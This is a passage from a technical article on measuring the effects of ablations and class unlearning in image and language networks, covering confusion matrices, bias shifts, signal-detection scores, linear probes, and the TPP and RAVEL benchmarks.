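| Automobile → truck (CIFAR-10) | 90.1 | 76.7 | 6.5 | 83.6 |
| Beaver → shrew (CIFAR-100) | 74.9 | 56.8 | 6.5 | 71.4 |

Forget accuracy is zero for all four kinds of model. It depends only on the diagonal entry of the automobile row. When that entry is zero, the 1,000 automobile test images can be distributed among the other nine labels in any way. Retrained models and SalUn differ only in that distribution and in the underlying logits.

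The accepted share is not a confusion-matrix entry, because the truck classifier applies a threshold to only one logit. An automobile image can pass the threshold and still get the label "ship". The same comparison would be simpler with the share of automobile images labeled "truck", which anyone can calculate from a confusion matrix.

TREW's good result is partly built in. It fine-tunes the model on images of the forgotten class toward a chosen set of probabilities:

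new probability of class *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(β × similarity of *y* to the forgotten class)

The forgotten class gets probability zero, and with β = 0 the other probabilities keep their old proportions, as if a very large negative bias had been added to the forgotten class's logit. A model trained toward these probabilities scored 47.2 percent for automobiles, compared with 90.1 percent for the retrained models. So the nearest-class test, unlike recall, can distinguish retraining from simply removing the label.

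In the same experiments, raising β to 10 brought the score to 82.1 percent. At β = 20 the score was 98.6 percent, higher than that of the retrained models, but accuracy on the remaining classes had dropped from about 94 to 77.7 percent. A higher score is not always better, since a model that labeled every automobile "truck" would also score higher than the retrained models.

The paper also used U-LiRA, a test in which an attacker tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones by their outputs. An accuracy of 50 percent would mean the attacker can't tell them apart. The attacker reached 97.5 percent against SalUn, 71.9 against SCRUB and 71.1 against TREW. The results of the two tests agree for SalUn but not for SCRUB, which scored 9.7 percent on the nearest-class test for automobiles. TREW's large advantage over SCRUB therefore depends on the nearest-class test, which measures almost exactly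 what TREW trains for.

### Unlearning the willow tree

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* gives an example in which the remaining block of the matrix matters as much as the target's row. After the TREW method removed "willow tree" from a network trained on CIFAR-100, the network classified 25 percent of the willow images as "palm tree", 17 percent as "forest" and 14 percent as "oak tree". These are plausible substitutes, and the edit looks successful from the target's row alone.

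Accuracy on "maple tree", however, fell from 73 to 47 percent. Removing only the willow label could not have caused this drop, because a correctly classified maple image stays correct when a competing label disappears. The edit must therefore have changed other logits too. Fine-tuning probably raised the logits for "palm tree", "forest" and "oak tree" on any image that looks like a willow, including some maples. The maple row of the confusion matrix would confirm this if most of the newly misclassified maples had moved to those three labels.

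Other evidence suggests that these trees are easy to confuse. *The Confusion is Real* reports that a ResNet-50 labeled three photographs of yellow, orange or red maples "maple tree". After the leaves were recolored green, it labeled two of the photographs "oak tree" and one "willow tree". A network that relies this much on leaf color has little other evidence to distinguish a green maple from similar trees.

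The next largest losses were 7 points each for "lion" and "otter", 6 for "boy" and 5 for "dinosaur". The dissertation suggests that these classes also look somewhat like willows. For lions, chance seems a more likely explanation, since each class has only 100 test images and these are among the largest drops in 99 classes. The 26-point drop for "maple" is much harder to explain by chance, yet it lowers the average accuracy of the retained classes by only about a quarter of a point.

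### Suppressing a "church" feature

Most ablations switch a component fully off, which gives only one difference matrix. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, instead weakened a feature by degrees and recorded the labels at each step. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten very different classes, including churches, petrol pumps and golf balls. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activity down into separate features, and found one feature that was strongly active for churches. The suppression works on the weights of the final layer:

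new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here *c* is how strongly the feature contributes to the input that the weight acts on, and α is the strength of the suppression. Accuracy on churches was stable at first, then dropped sharply to nearly zero, with little effect on the other classes. As the network stopped predicting "church", its predictions for church images spread over the other labels. Flovik repeated the experiment with ten differently initialized autoencoders and got consistent results.

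The label an image receives after the suppression can be informative. For example, the network first labeled a photograph of a golf ball with a church in the background "church", then labeled it "golf ball" after the suppression. Both labels are valid for this image, so the network replaced one correct answer with another. If the new label had been "petrol pump", the church class would still have lost one image, but the new answer would have been wrong.

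The formula scales the weights leading to every class, so suppression can change the other classes' logits as well as the church logit. Church images therefore won't necessarily get the label that previously ranked second. Their labels depend partly on how much each of the other logits is affected by the same inputs.

Another of Flovik's experiments would benefit from a difference matrix. A "tower" feature responded to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik concludes that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws. But the gain could also have come from a weaker rival, as in case C, if the network had mislabeled some chain saws "petrol pump" and the suppression lowered the petrol-pump logit on those images. The chain-saw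 row would help to decide between these explanations, because a weaker rival would be enough to explain the gain if all the newly correct images had previously been labeled "petrol pump".

Labels can also change before a feature's evidence is gone. Flovik calculated the strength at which the church logit, without its constant term, reaches zero, and compared it with the strength at which half the church images lose their label. The two were close in the ResNet. In a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, the labels changed at a clearly lower strength. Flovik attributes this partly to less confident logits, which another class's logit can exceed sooner. If an entry grows by 50 images, the target may therefore have lost all of its evidence or only a small part of it.

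### Claims that need a reference model

Confusion-matrix entries from before and after an ablation are enough to support claims about labels. They can show that the ablation increased the number of cat images labeled "dog" by 45, that the new false positives all came from one class, or that a loss of accuracy did not involve the target class. Combined with the intact network's runner-up labels, they can also prove that the ablation changed more than the target's logit.

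Supporting the claim that a model behaves as if it had never seen a class requires comparing it with a model retrained without that class. An unlearned model's confusion matrix alone can't show whether a network trained without willows would also classify 25 percent of willows as palm trees or recognize only 47 percent of maples. The dissertation gives no retrained reference for willows, but it does give one for automobiles, where both the unlearned and the retrained model classified most of the images as "truck".

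Even with a retrained model as a reference, a mismatch is hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues object to judging unlearning by similarity to one retrained model, because a different training procedure on the same retained data could produce quite different outputs. Their extreme example is a network with random weights, which contains no information about the deleted images but behaves nothing like a retrained model. By this argument, SalUn's 6.5 percent on the nearest-class test shows that it classifies automobiles differently from a retrained model, but not that it still has information about them.

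The retrained models in the nearest-class test agreed closely, with a standard deviation of about one point for automobiles, but they shared a training procedure. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained the original model on one part of the training set and the reference on the other, the reference score fell from 90.1 to 83.1 percent. TREW scored 86.1 percent in that setup, slightly above the reference, whereas it had previously scored below it. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, although SalUn's 2.1 percent was still far below the reference.

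An ablation removes a component rather than a set of training images, so there is no retrained network to compare it with. The natural comparisons are with the intact network's runner-up labels and with the difference matrices from ablating random components of the same size. If removing random components also makes the network label cats as dogs, that error reflects how similar the two classes are and isn't specific to the component being studied.

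## Scores taken before the label is chosen

Scores computed from the logits can distinguish a mild bias against the target from a loss of evidence for it, which a confusion matrix can't do because it records which logit was highest on each image but not by how much.

### A constant shift leaves the ranking alone

If *p* is the softmax probability of the target, its log-odds are

log(p / (1 − p)) = target's logit − log(sum of the exponentials of the other logits)

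Adding a constant *b* to the target's logit adds *b* to the log-odds on every image, so the ranking stays the same.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as a constant added to the target's logit increases from very low to very high. The network as trained corresponds to one point on this curve, and the ablations in cases D and E move it to other points on the same curve. In case E, the ablation moves it to the corner where both rates are zero, but the area under the curve stays the same.

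Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, did this to real networks. In the final layer, each class's logit is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the class's bias term. Their diagnostic baseline, BiasShift, subtracts a fixed amount from the forgotten class's bias term and changes nothing else. With ResNet-18 and one forgotten class, it gave these accuracies:

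| Images | Amount subtracted | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 93.20 → 0.00 | 95.53 → 96.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 76.00 → 0.00 | 76.49 → 76.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 52.0 → 0.00 | 65.18 → 65.26 |

Retain accuracy rises slightly because some images that the model wrongly gave the forgotten label now get the correct label. The features and weights are unchanged, so the AUROC must be too, and adding the constant back would restore the class completely.

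A very low bias term doesn't prove that an unlearning method took this shortcut. Zheng and colleagues found much lower bias terms for the missing classes even in a network retrained from scratch. For each training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's bias term is *p* − 1 if the image belongs to the class and *p* if it doesn't, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that class. If the class has no training images, every gradient is positive, so each step of plain gradient descent lowers the term.

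### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the evidence distributions for signal and noise, in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, and *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

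d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −(z(R) + z(F)) / 2

where *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, as before. A positive *c* means that the network needs a lot of evidence before it uses the label. The worked cases give these values:

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity *d′* | 2.85 | 1.70 | 2.19 | 2.79 | 2.89 | 0.68 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.58 | 1.69 | 0.25 | −0.01 | −0.61 | 2.92 |

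In case D, sensitivity hardly changes and the criterion falls by 1.2, as expected for a pure shift in bias. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this shift at all.

Case E also changes only the bias, but its sensitivity appears to collapse. The formula fails because *z*(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which produces the 0.68. Once a label has disappeared, discrimination can't be estimated from the labels, so researchers have to use the logits.

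Case A changes both *d′* and the criterion *c*, but the rise in *c* is partly automatic. Because *c* is measured from the midpoint, a fall of 1 in *z*(*R*) alone lowers *d′* by 1 and raises *c* by 0.5, so a rise in *c* is not enough to show a shift in bias. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is easier to interpret. It is measured by adding a constant to the target's logit until the network makes its original 20 false positives again, then recounting the true positives. In case E this gives 80 percent, the original recall. In case A it gives about 38 percent under the normal model. On that estimate, 42 of the 60 lost points come from worse discrimination and the other 18 from a stricter threshold.

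In Case C, the ablation didn't change the target's logit, but the result looks almost like a shift in bias toward the target. The formulas use only labels, which can change in the same way whether the target's logit rises or a rival's falls.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) describes an intervention that nearly tripled recall without improving discrimination. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B graded photographs of buildings taken after earthquakes and flagged only 27.0 percent of the unsafe ones. Adding a fear-associated direction to its activations raised this to 75.7 percent, while random directions of the same size had no significant effect. The criterion fell by 1.515 and sensitivity by 0.493, which implies that the model went from flagging none of the 28 other buildings to flagging about 10.

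The fall in sensitivity is much less certain than the shift in the criterion. The original model made no false alarms, so its sensitivity depends on the correction for zero counts. A single false alarm would have removed most of the apparent fall.

The distinction also matters when two models have similar accuracy. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared language models on a test of when to call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, while Phi called it on most examples. Adding a direction from Mistral-24B's own activations while it ran raised its share of calls from 37 to 55 percent and moved the criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3.2 points. An intervention inside a network can therefore act mainly on how readily the network gives an answer. Dong and colleagues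 caution that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples, so values from different test sets aren't comparable.

Sensitivity can also be calculated from the AUROC, as *d′* = √2 × *z*(AUROC). *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models distinguish AI-written from human-written texts, uses this formula because the result doesn't depend on the model's threshold. It reports the criterion separately, which is necessary because two models with identical AUROC can have very different criteria (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026). An ablation study that reported only AUROC would miss cases D and E.

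### Raw logits, centered logits and margins

A fall in the target's raw logit is not valid evidence by itself. If an ablation lowers all the logits on an image by 2, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the label, the margin and the softmax probabilities. The raw logit could define the target's behavior in the invented cases because no ablation there moved all the logits together, but a real ablation may well do so.

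Two scores remove such a common shift. One is the margin, and the other is the centered logit:

centered logit of the target = logit of the target − mean of all the logits on that image

The margin determines the label, so it is the better score for explaining why an image changed label. But it also changes whenever the strongest rival's logit changes. In case B, if the neighbor's logit falls by 3 on one of its own images, the target's margin there can rise by as much as 3. The target's centered logit rises by only 0.3 with ten classes and by 0.003 with 1,000, so the centered logit nearly passes the stillness test.

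Centering also has a drawback, because it gives classes with almost no chance of being chosen the same weight as close competitors. With 1,000 classes, lowering the logits of 500 irrelevant classes by 2 raises the target's centered logit by 1 without changing any label.

The choice between these scores also affects the AUROC. If an ablation shifts all of an image's logits by the same amount, but that amount varies between images, the ranking of images by raw logit can change completely without any change in the predicted labels. Such shifts do not affect rankings by centered logit or margin.

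A one-vs-rest AUROC can also be high when the network confuses the target with one other class. Suppose a network separates the target perfectly from every class but one, and can't separate it from that one at all. With ten classes, the AUROC is (8 + 0.5)/9, or 0.944. With 1,000 classes, it is 0.9995. The AUROC for the target against that one class would be 0.5 in both cases.

### Splitting a change in recall

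Researchers can use the logits from before and after an ablation to estimate how much of a change in recall came from the target's logit and how much from its rivals' logits. They center the logits for each target image, then compute recall twice more, first with only the target's centered logit replaced by its value after the ablation, and then with only the rivals' replaced.

Here are four invented target images in a three-class network. Each cell lists the centered logits of the target class, its neighbor and a third class, in that order. An image keeps the target's label if the first number is the highest.

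| Image | Before | After | Only the target's replaced | Only the rivals' replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, −4 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −4 (lost) | 3, 1, −1 (kept) |
| 2 | 3, 0, −3 | 2, 4, −6 | 2, 0, −3 (kept) | 3, 4, −6 (lost) |
| 3 | 3, 1, −4 | 1.5, 2, −3.5 | 1.5, 1, −4 (kept) | 3, 2, −3.5 (kept) |
| 4 | 5, −1, −4 | 4, 0, −4 | 4, −1, −4 (kept) | 5, 0, −4 (kept) |
| Recall | 100% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

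The change in the target's score is enough on its own to change the label of image 1, and the change in the rivals' scores is enough to change the label of image 2. Image 3 changes label only when both changes occur. The 75-point fall therefore splits into 25 points from the target, 25 from the rivals and 25 from the two together.

This split depends on the centering. If we subtract the mean of the two rivals' logits instead of the mean of all three, the ablation changes image 3's centered logits from 4.5, 2.5, −2.5 to 2.25, 2.75, −2.75. Replacing only the target's value gives 2.25 against 2.5, so the target no longer has the highest score. The target's share rises to 50 points and the joint share falls to zero, although the network, the ablation and the labels are the same.

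Neither version is the correct one, because the labels depend only on differences between logits, and a difference can shrink when either the higher logit falls or the lower one rises. If the mean includes the target and only the target's raw logit falls, the mean falls too, so the rivals' centered logits appear to rise. In a three-class network, a raw fall of 3 becomes a fall of 2 for the target and a rise of 1 for each rival. With 1,000 classes, this effect is negligible. Papers that use the method should state which centering they use, and those with few classes should report the split under both.

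The split also doesn't separate bias from discrimination. In case E, it would correctly assign nearly the whole loss to the target's logit, but it wouldn't show that the logit fell just as far on every other image. Detecting that requires the AUROC or the logits of the other images.

### Several scores for one ablation

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* shows why it helps to report several of these scores together. The network sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2 percent accuracy. The study examined eight learned features and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. Suppressing a feature at every position in the image lowered the true class's logit by 0.098 on average and its margin by 0.113. The true class's probability fell by less than 0.001, and no predicted label changed.

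Labels alone would suggest that these features do nothing. The logits show small effects, and comparing them with the margins shows what happened to the strongest rival:

| Suppressed feature | Fall in logit | Fall in margin | Implied change in best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing and engine regions of the Boeing 747 | 0.237 | 0.352 | +0.115 |
| Struts between the wings of biplanes | 0.121 | 0.186 | +0.065 |
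| Windows of commercial airliners | 0.074 | 0.016 | −0.058 |

Suppressing the window feature lowered the best rival's logit by most of the amount that it lowered the target's. Many airliners have similar rows of windows, so suppressing the feature probably removed evidence for several families. The window feature contributes about a third as much as the 747 feature when measured by the raw logit, but about a twentieth as much when measured by the margin.

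The study also blurred parts of the images. Blurring the area around the flap fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wing, lowered the margin by 6.3 and changed 54 percent of the labels. Blurring around the landing gear of the Boeing 737 lowered the margin by 5.7 but changed only 4 percent of the labels, presumably because the 737 images started with much larger margins.

Suppressing random features had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given image. A more serious gap is that all 50 of the top patches for the 747 feature came from photographs of 747s. The results therefore don't show whether suppressing the feature also lowers the 747 logit on other aircraft, so they can't rule out a shift in bias.

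### What a linear probe can show

AUROC measures how well the network's logit for the target ranks the images. The features used to compute that logit may contain more information than the logit does. Researchers can test this by freezing the features and training a linear probe on labeled images of every class.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* applied this test to networks that had unlearned one class. One of the unlearning methods, NegGrad+, raises the loss on the forgotten class while keeping it low on the others. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class:

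| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 74.40 | 75.00 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 0.00 | 77.80 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 0.00 | 67.20 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00 | 77.35 | 0.00 | 85.20 |

After SalUn, the network never labels CIFAR-10 images of the forgotten class correctly, yet a probe still classifies 92.57 percent of them correctly. A probe also reaches 77.35 percent on a network retrained without the class, because features learned for the other nine classes help to separate the tenth. Only the excess over the retrained network, here about 15 points, is therefore evidence of retained knowledge. On CIFAR-100, SalUn scores 7 points below the retrained network, so there is no excess.

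Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, likewise report how much more recoverable a class is than in a matched retrained network. They also caution that a probe trained on labeled images of the forgotten class may construct a new region for the class instead of finding an old one.

The final-layer experiments in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* are more direct. SalUn and further training on the retained classes both reduced forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.00 percent, even when they edited only the final layer. SalUn's retain accuracy was 93.38 percent when it edited only that layer, compared with 93.19 percent when it edited the whole network.

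The change in the final layer doesn't have to be a constant shift. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* analyzes an idealized network in which all images of a class have the same features, and proves that NegGrad unlearning turns the forgotten class's weights to point away from those features. The target's logit then becomes negative on its own images and slightly positive on all others. Every target image therefore ranks below every other image, which gives an AUROC of 0. The logit still separates the class perfectly, but with the sign reversed. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore evidence that the logit still separates the class, while one near 0.5 would mean that it no longer does.

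*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* compared the weights SalUn selects with a random selection of the same size and with no selection. Output accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was zero in every case, and probe scores differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. So the selected weights were no more specific to the class than random ones, although someone who looked only at SalUn's forget accuracy would have credited them with the whole effect.

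The paper's explanation is that about 92 percent of the squared gradient of the forgetting loss on CIFAR-10 already lies in the later layers, so any selection changes much the same part of the network. To test this, the researchers froze the last block and the final layer and edited only earlier weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0 and 4 percent, so the network can lose the label through changes almost anywhere. The probe score was 96.8 percent, close to the 98.0 percent after ordinary SalUn.

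The retrained network scored 91.8 percent with this paper's probe, compared with 77.35 percent in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, although both papers used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's excess is 5 points in this paper but negative in the other. A retrained baseline is therefore valid only for scores obtained with the same probe, classes and training procedure.

The measured gap also depends on the type of test. The paper also classified images by their distance to the average features of five examples of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, this test recognized 93.2 percent after SalUn and 41.5 percent after retraining, a gap of 52 points, compared with 6 points for the probe. On CIFAR-100, the SalUn and retrained models both scored 25.5 percent, barely above the 22.4 percent for an untrained network. All of these results come from one small architecture and two datasets of small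 photographs.

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Many researchers use probes to choose what to ablate. They train a probe for some quantity, remove the probe's direction from the network's activations, and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. They take a large drop as a sign that the network needs the quantity, and a drop near zero as a sign that it doesn't.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the ablation doesn't remove the quantity. The experiments used small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones. After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In one model, the new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the ablation.

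For example, suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value *y* twice, as the pair (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating the first copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can still read *y* from the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy, but doesn't change if it uses the second.

To test whether the models needed the information, Jiang removed directions one at a time, training a new probe after each, until no linear probe did better than chance or the number of directions reached a set limit. The results reversed the earlier conclusion. Ablating a single direction had removed at most 4.9 percent of the models' accuracy on the bit-counting task and a second task. Ablating the larger set removed between 78 and 98 percent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while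 ablating random sets of the same size removed at most 4 percent.

Erasure can miss a quantity that survives in a nonlinear form, which no linear probe can detect. In one small model, a new probe was close to chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. In larger pretrained models, the erasure often ran out of directions to remove before the probes reached chance.

If ablating a component lowers a class's recall from 80 to 20 percent, the component is "necessary" in the sense that the later layers, as trained, depended on it. The result doesn't show that the component held the only information about the class. To support that stronger claim, a new probe trained on the ablated activations would have to fail, and by more than one trained after removing random components of the same size.

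### When output scores are enough

However, if the behavior in question is the label the network gives, information the network doesn't use is irrelevant. A probe is a new classifier, so its success shows what another classifier could do with the features.

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, provide evidence that readable information can differ greatly in how easily a network uses it. They studied networks trained to sort dogs into small and big, using photographs in which small dogs were mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. They applied seven methods for reducing the networks' reliance on the background. Probes could still read the background with about 95 percent accuracy, with little variation between methods. Lu and Ji then amplified the background's contribution to the features and passed the result to each network's final layer. Accuracy on the worst-affected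 group of images fell by 10.8 points for one method and 45.8 for another, a difference that could not be predicted from the probe scores.

A study of how a component affects the network's labels can rely on output scores, as long as it separates the target from its rivals and distinguishes a loss of evidence from a shift in bias. Probes are necessary to support a claim that information is gone, as in unlearning for privacy. BiasShift passes every test of the label, but anyone with access to the CIFAR-10 network's weights can undo it by adding 15 to a single number.

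## Contrasts between the target class and other classes

An ablation that damages the whole network also lowers the target's score. A contrast corrects for this by subtracting the effect on the other classes:

contrast = fall in the target's score − average fall in the other classes' scores

If an ablation lowers all ten recalls in a ten-class network by 30 points, the target's recall alone suggests a large contribution, but the contrast is zero. In case B of the worked example, the target's recall doesn't change. If the network labeled the neighbor's 60 images correctly before the ablation, the neighbor's recall falls by 60 points, which averages to 6.7 points across the nine other classes. The contrast is then −6.7, which doesn't indicate that the component helps recognize the target.

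Subtraction doesn't remove output bias, though. In case E, the target's recall falls by 80 points, while the other classes' recalls can only rise, because up to 20 images that were misclassified as the target may now be classified correctly. The contrast is therefore 80 to 82 points, compared with about 61 in case A, where the component supplied evidence for the target.

The contrast also doesn't remove all general damage, because an equal loss of evidence lowers recall more for some classes than for others. In the earlier table of recalls, a component specific to neither class would produce a contrast of 15 points between the classes that start at 80 and 95 percent. This is another reason to compare classes with similar starting recalls.

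### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this kind of contrast into a score called targeted probe perturbation (TPP). They wanted to grade sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Flovik used to find the "church" feature. A good autoencoder should have different features for different concepts, so ablating the features for one concept should leave the others alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made TPP part of a suite of eight tests. It works as follows:

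1. Collect texts that each belong to exactly one class. One of SAEBench's sets contains short biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.
2. Run the texts through a language model, store the activations of one layer, and train a separate linear probe for each class that answers yes or no.
3. For class *i*, give each feature a score: how strongly the feature's direction pushes the class's probe toward "yes", multiplied by the feature's mean activation on the class's texts minus its mean activation on other texts. Choose the features with the highest scores.
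4. Set the chosen features to zero. SAEBench repeats the test with between 5 and 500 features.
5. Test every probe *j* on a set that combines texts from class *j* with a random mix of the rest, and record how far its accuracy falls.
6. Average the falls for the probes whose own features were ablated, and subtract the average of all the other falls.

If *A*(*j*) is the accuracy of probe *j* before the ablation and *A*(*i*, *j*) its accuracy without the features for class *i*,

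TPP = mean of [A(j) − A(i, j)] over i = j − mean of [A(j) − A(i, j)] over i ≠ j

The printed formula in both papers is accuracy after the ablation minus accuracy before, which would give a successful ablation a negative score. The 2024 paper's formula also has a maximum where SAEBench's has a mean. The formula above follows the papers' verbal descriptions instead.

Here is an invented example with three classes. Each entry is the fall in a probe's accuracy, in points:

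| Features ablated | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| Attorney | 8 | 26 | 1 |
| Dentist | 1 | 1 | 34 |

The diagonal entries average 30 points and the other six average 4, so TPP is 26 points, or 0.26. This is a score for the whole autoencoder. A study of one class needs only that class's row, where the contrast is 23.5 points for accountants, 21.5 for attorneys and 33 for dentists.

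The second factor in step 3 partly protects against output bias. A feature that is equally active on every text adds a constant to the probe's output, and ablating it could make the probe answer "no" to everything. Its mean activation is the same on both groups of texts, so it scores zero and the method doesn't choose it.

### What the probes can't show

Separate probes remove the competition between labels that raised the target's recall in case C. The accountant and attorney probes classify each text independently, so a text can receive both labels or neither, and lowering the attorney probe's output can't change the accountant probe's prediction.

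A TPP score describes the probes instead of the model's own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues compute TPP from stored activations without running the rest of the language model, which makes it fast. But the later layers never receive the altered activations, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the ablated features. It also doesn't show that the ablation removed the information, because nobody retrains the probes afterward.

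SAEBench shows this limit with autoencoders trained on two versions of the language model Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with its initial random weights. The autoencoders for the random version got higher TPP scores, although that model has no useful behavior to explain. The paper warns against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

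A low starting point can't fully explain this, since it also leaves less room to fall. Perhaps more texts lay close to the random model's probe thresholds, where a small change can reverse a classification. The 2024 paper found that TPP generally rises as an autoencoder trains, as a measure of autoencoder quality should, which counts in the score's favor.

### Differences, ratios and the size of the edit

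A difference between two falls depends on how much the ablation changed in total. Suppose that removing either of two components has these effects, in points:

| | Component P | Component Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fall for the target | 40 | 12 |
| Average fall for other classes | 20 | 1 |
| Difference | 20 | 11 |
| Ratio | 2 | 12 |

P ranks first by difference, and Q ranks first by ratio. P has the larger effect on the target class, but it also does half as much damage to the average other class. Q has a smaller effect, nearly all of which is specific to the target.

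Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, object that because TPP is a difference, it gives a higher score to whichever method edits the network more. They compared a sparse autoencoder with their own method, which reads concepts from the signs of individual activations. To make the comparison fair, they rescaled their edits so that both methods changed each activation vector by the same fraction of its length. The autoencoder scored higher when they ablated one feature (0.016 against 0.000) or two (0.019 against 0.000). The scores did not clearly differ at 5, 10 or 20 features, and at 50 their own method scored higher, 0.044 against 0.027.

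Matching the size of the edits answers the objection, but these edits were very small. They changed the vectors by at most 2.4 percent, and no TPP score exceeded 4.4 points. It is still unknown which method would be better at removing a class entirely.

Ratios are unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. If Q's average fall for other classes were 0.5 points instead of 1, its ratio would double to 24. If the other classes improved slightly, the ratio would be negative. A component with a fall of only 0.3 points for the target and 0.02 for the others has almost no effect, yet its ratio is 15, higher than Q's.

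*CASL* (2026), a study of features in image generators, divides target change by non-target change. It uses absolute values to measure target change, which avoids a negative result but also counts a change in the wrong direction toward success.

A product is another option. *IWIBench* (2026), which tests edits meant to give a language model a new behavior, multiplies the share of the possible improvement on the target that the edit achieved by the share of previously correct control answers that remain correct. An edit has to do well on both to get a high reward. Because the second share counts only questions the model answered correctly before the edit, new correct answers on other control questions can't offset losses. The first share can't go below zero, so *IWIBench* also reports the signed changes and the raw counts.

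The most informative comparison holds one of the two effects fixed. SAEBench does this in its unlearning test, where the goal is to make a model forget dangerous biology. Karvonen and colleagues try many settings, keep those that leave accuracy on unrelated exam questions above 99 percent, and report the lowest biology accuracy among them. Researchers could settle the ranking of P and Q the same way, by weakening P until the target falls by only 12 points and then checking whether the other classes still lose more than 1 point.

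### When one neighbor takes all the damage

An average over other classes can hide a large loss in one of them. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) computes TPP for 50 ImageNet classes. If an ablation lowered one neighboring class's score by 40 points and left the other 48 unchanged, the average would fall by 0.8 points. In the earlier unlearning example, the average almost hid the loss on maple trees in the same way.

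A stricter contrast subtracts the largest fall instead of the average:

worst-case contrast = fall in the target's score − largest fall in any other class's score

In the three-class example, this gives 18 points for accountants, 18 for attorneys and 33 for dentists. The accountant features no longer look more specific than the attorney features, because their larger effect on the accountant probe comes with a larger effect on the attorney probe. A negative value would mean that another class's score fell more than the target's.

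The worst-case contrast gets harsher as researchers add classes, because the largest of many noisy falls tends to be exaggerated. They can limit this by choosing the neighbor in advance, from the intact network's confusion matrix, and reporting its fall next to the average. The average also depends on the choice of classes. Dentists are easy to tell from architects and filmmakers, but the biographies that SAEBench draws on also include surgeons, and adding them would probably lower the contrast for dentists without any change to the features.

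### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on facts about cities and other entities, tests whether researchers can change a language model's answers about one attribute without changing its answers about the others. Its data include 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language and time zone.

In its version, SAEBench copies the values of selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and has the model complete sentences about Paris. If the features encode only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The *cause* score is how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, the *isolation* score is how often the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two.

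This average is a contrast on a different scale. If *disturbance* is the share of other answers that change, isolation is 1 − disturbance, so

(cause + isolation) / 2 = (1 + cause − disturbance) / 2

Balanced accuracy is related to informedness in the same way and has the same problem. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, which average 0.5. Copying the whole vector from Tokyo to Paris would ideally give 1 and 0, which also average 0.5. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, half of the prompts are about the altered attribute and the rest are about other attributes. *MIB* describes copying the whole vector as a complete failure.

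RAVEL and TPP can disagree about which autoencoder is best. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, compared three types on both tests. On layer 14 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the order reversed completely:

| Autoencoder | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| AbsTopK | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| TopK | 0.36 | 0.74 |

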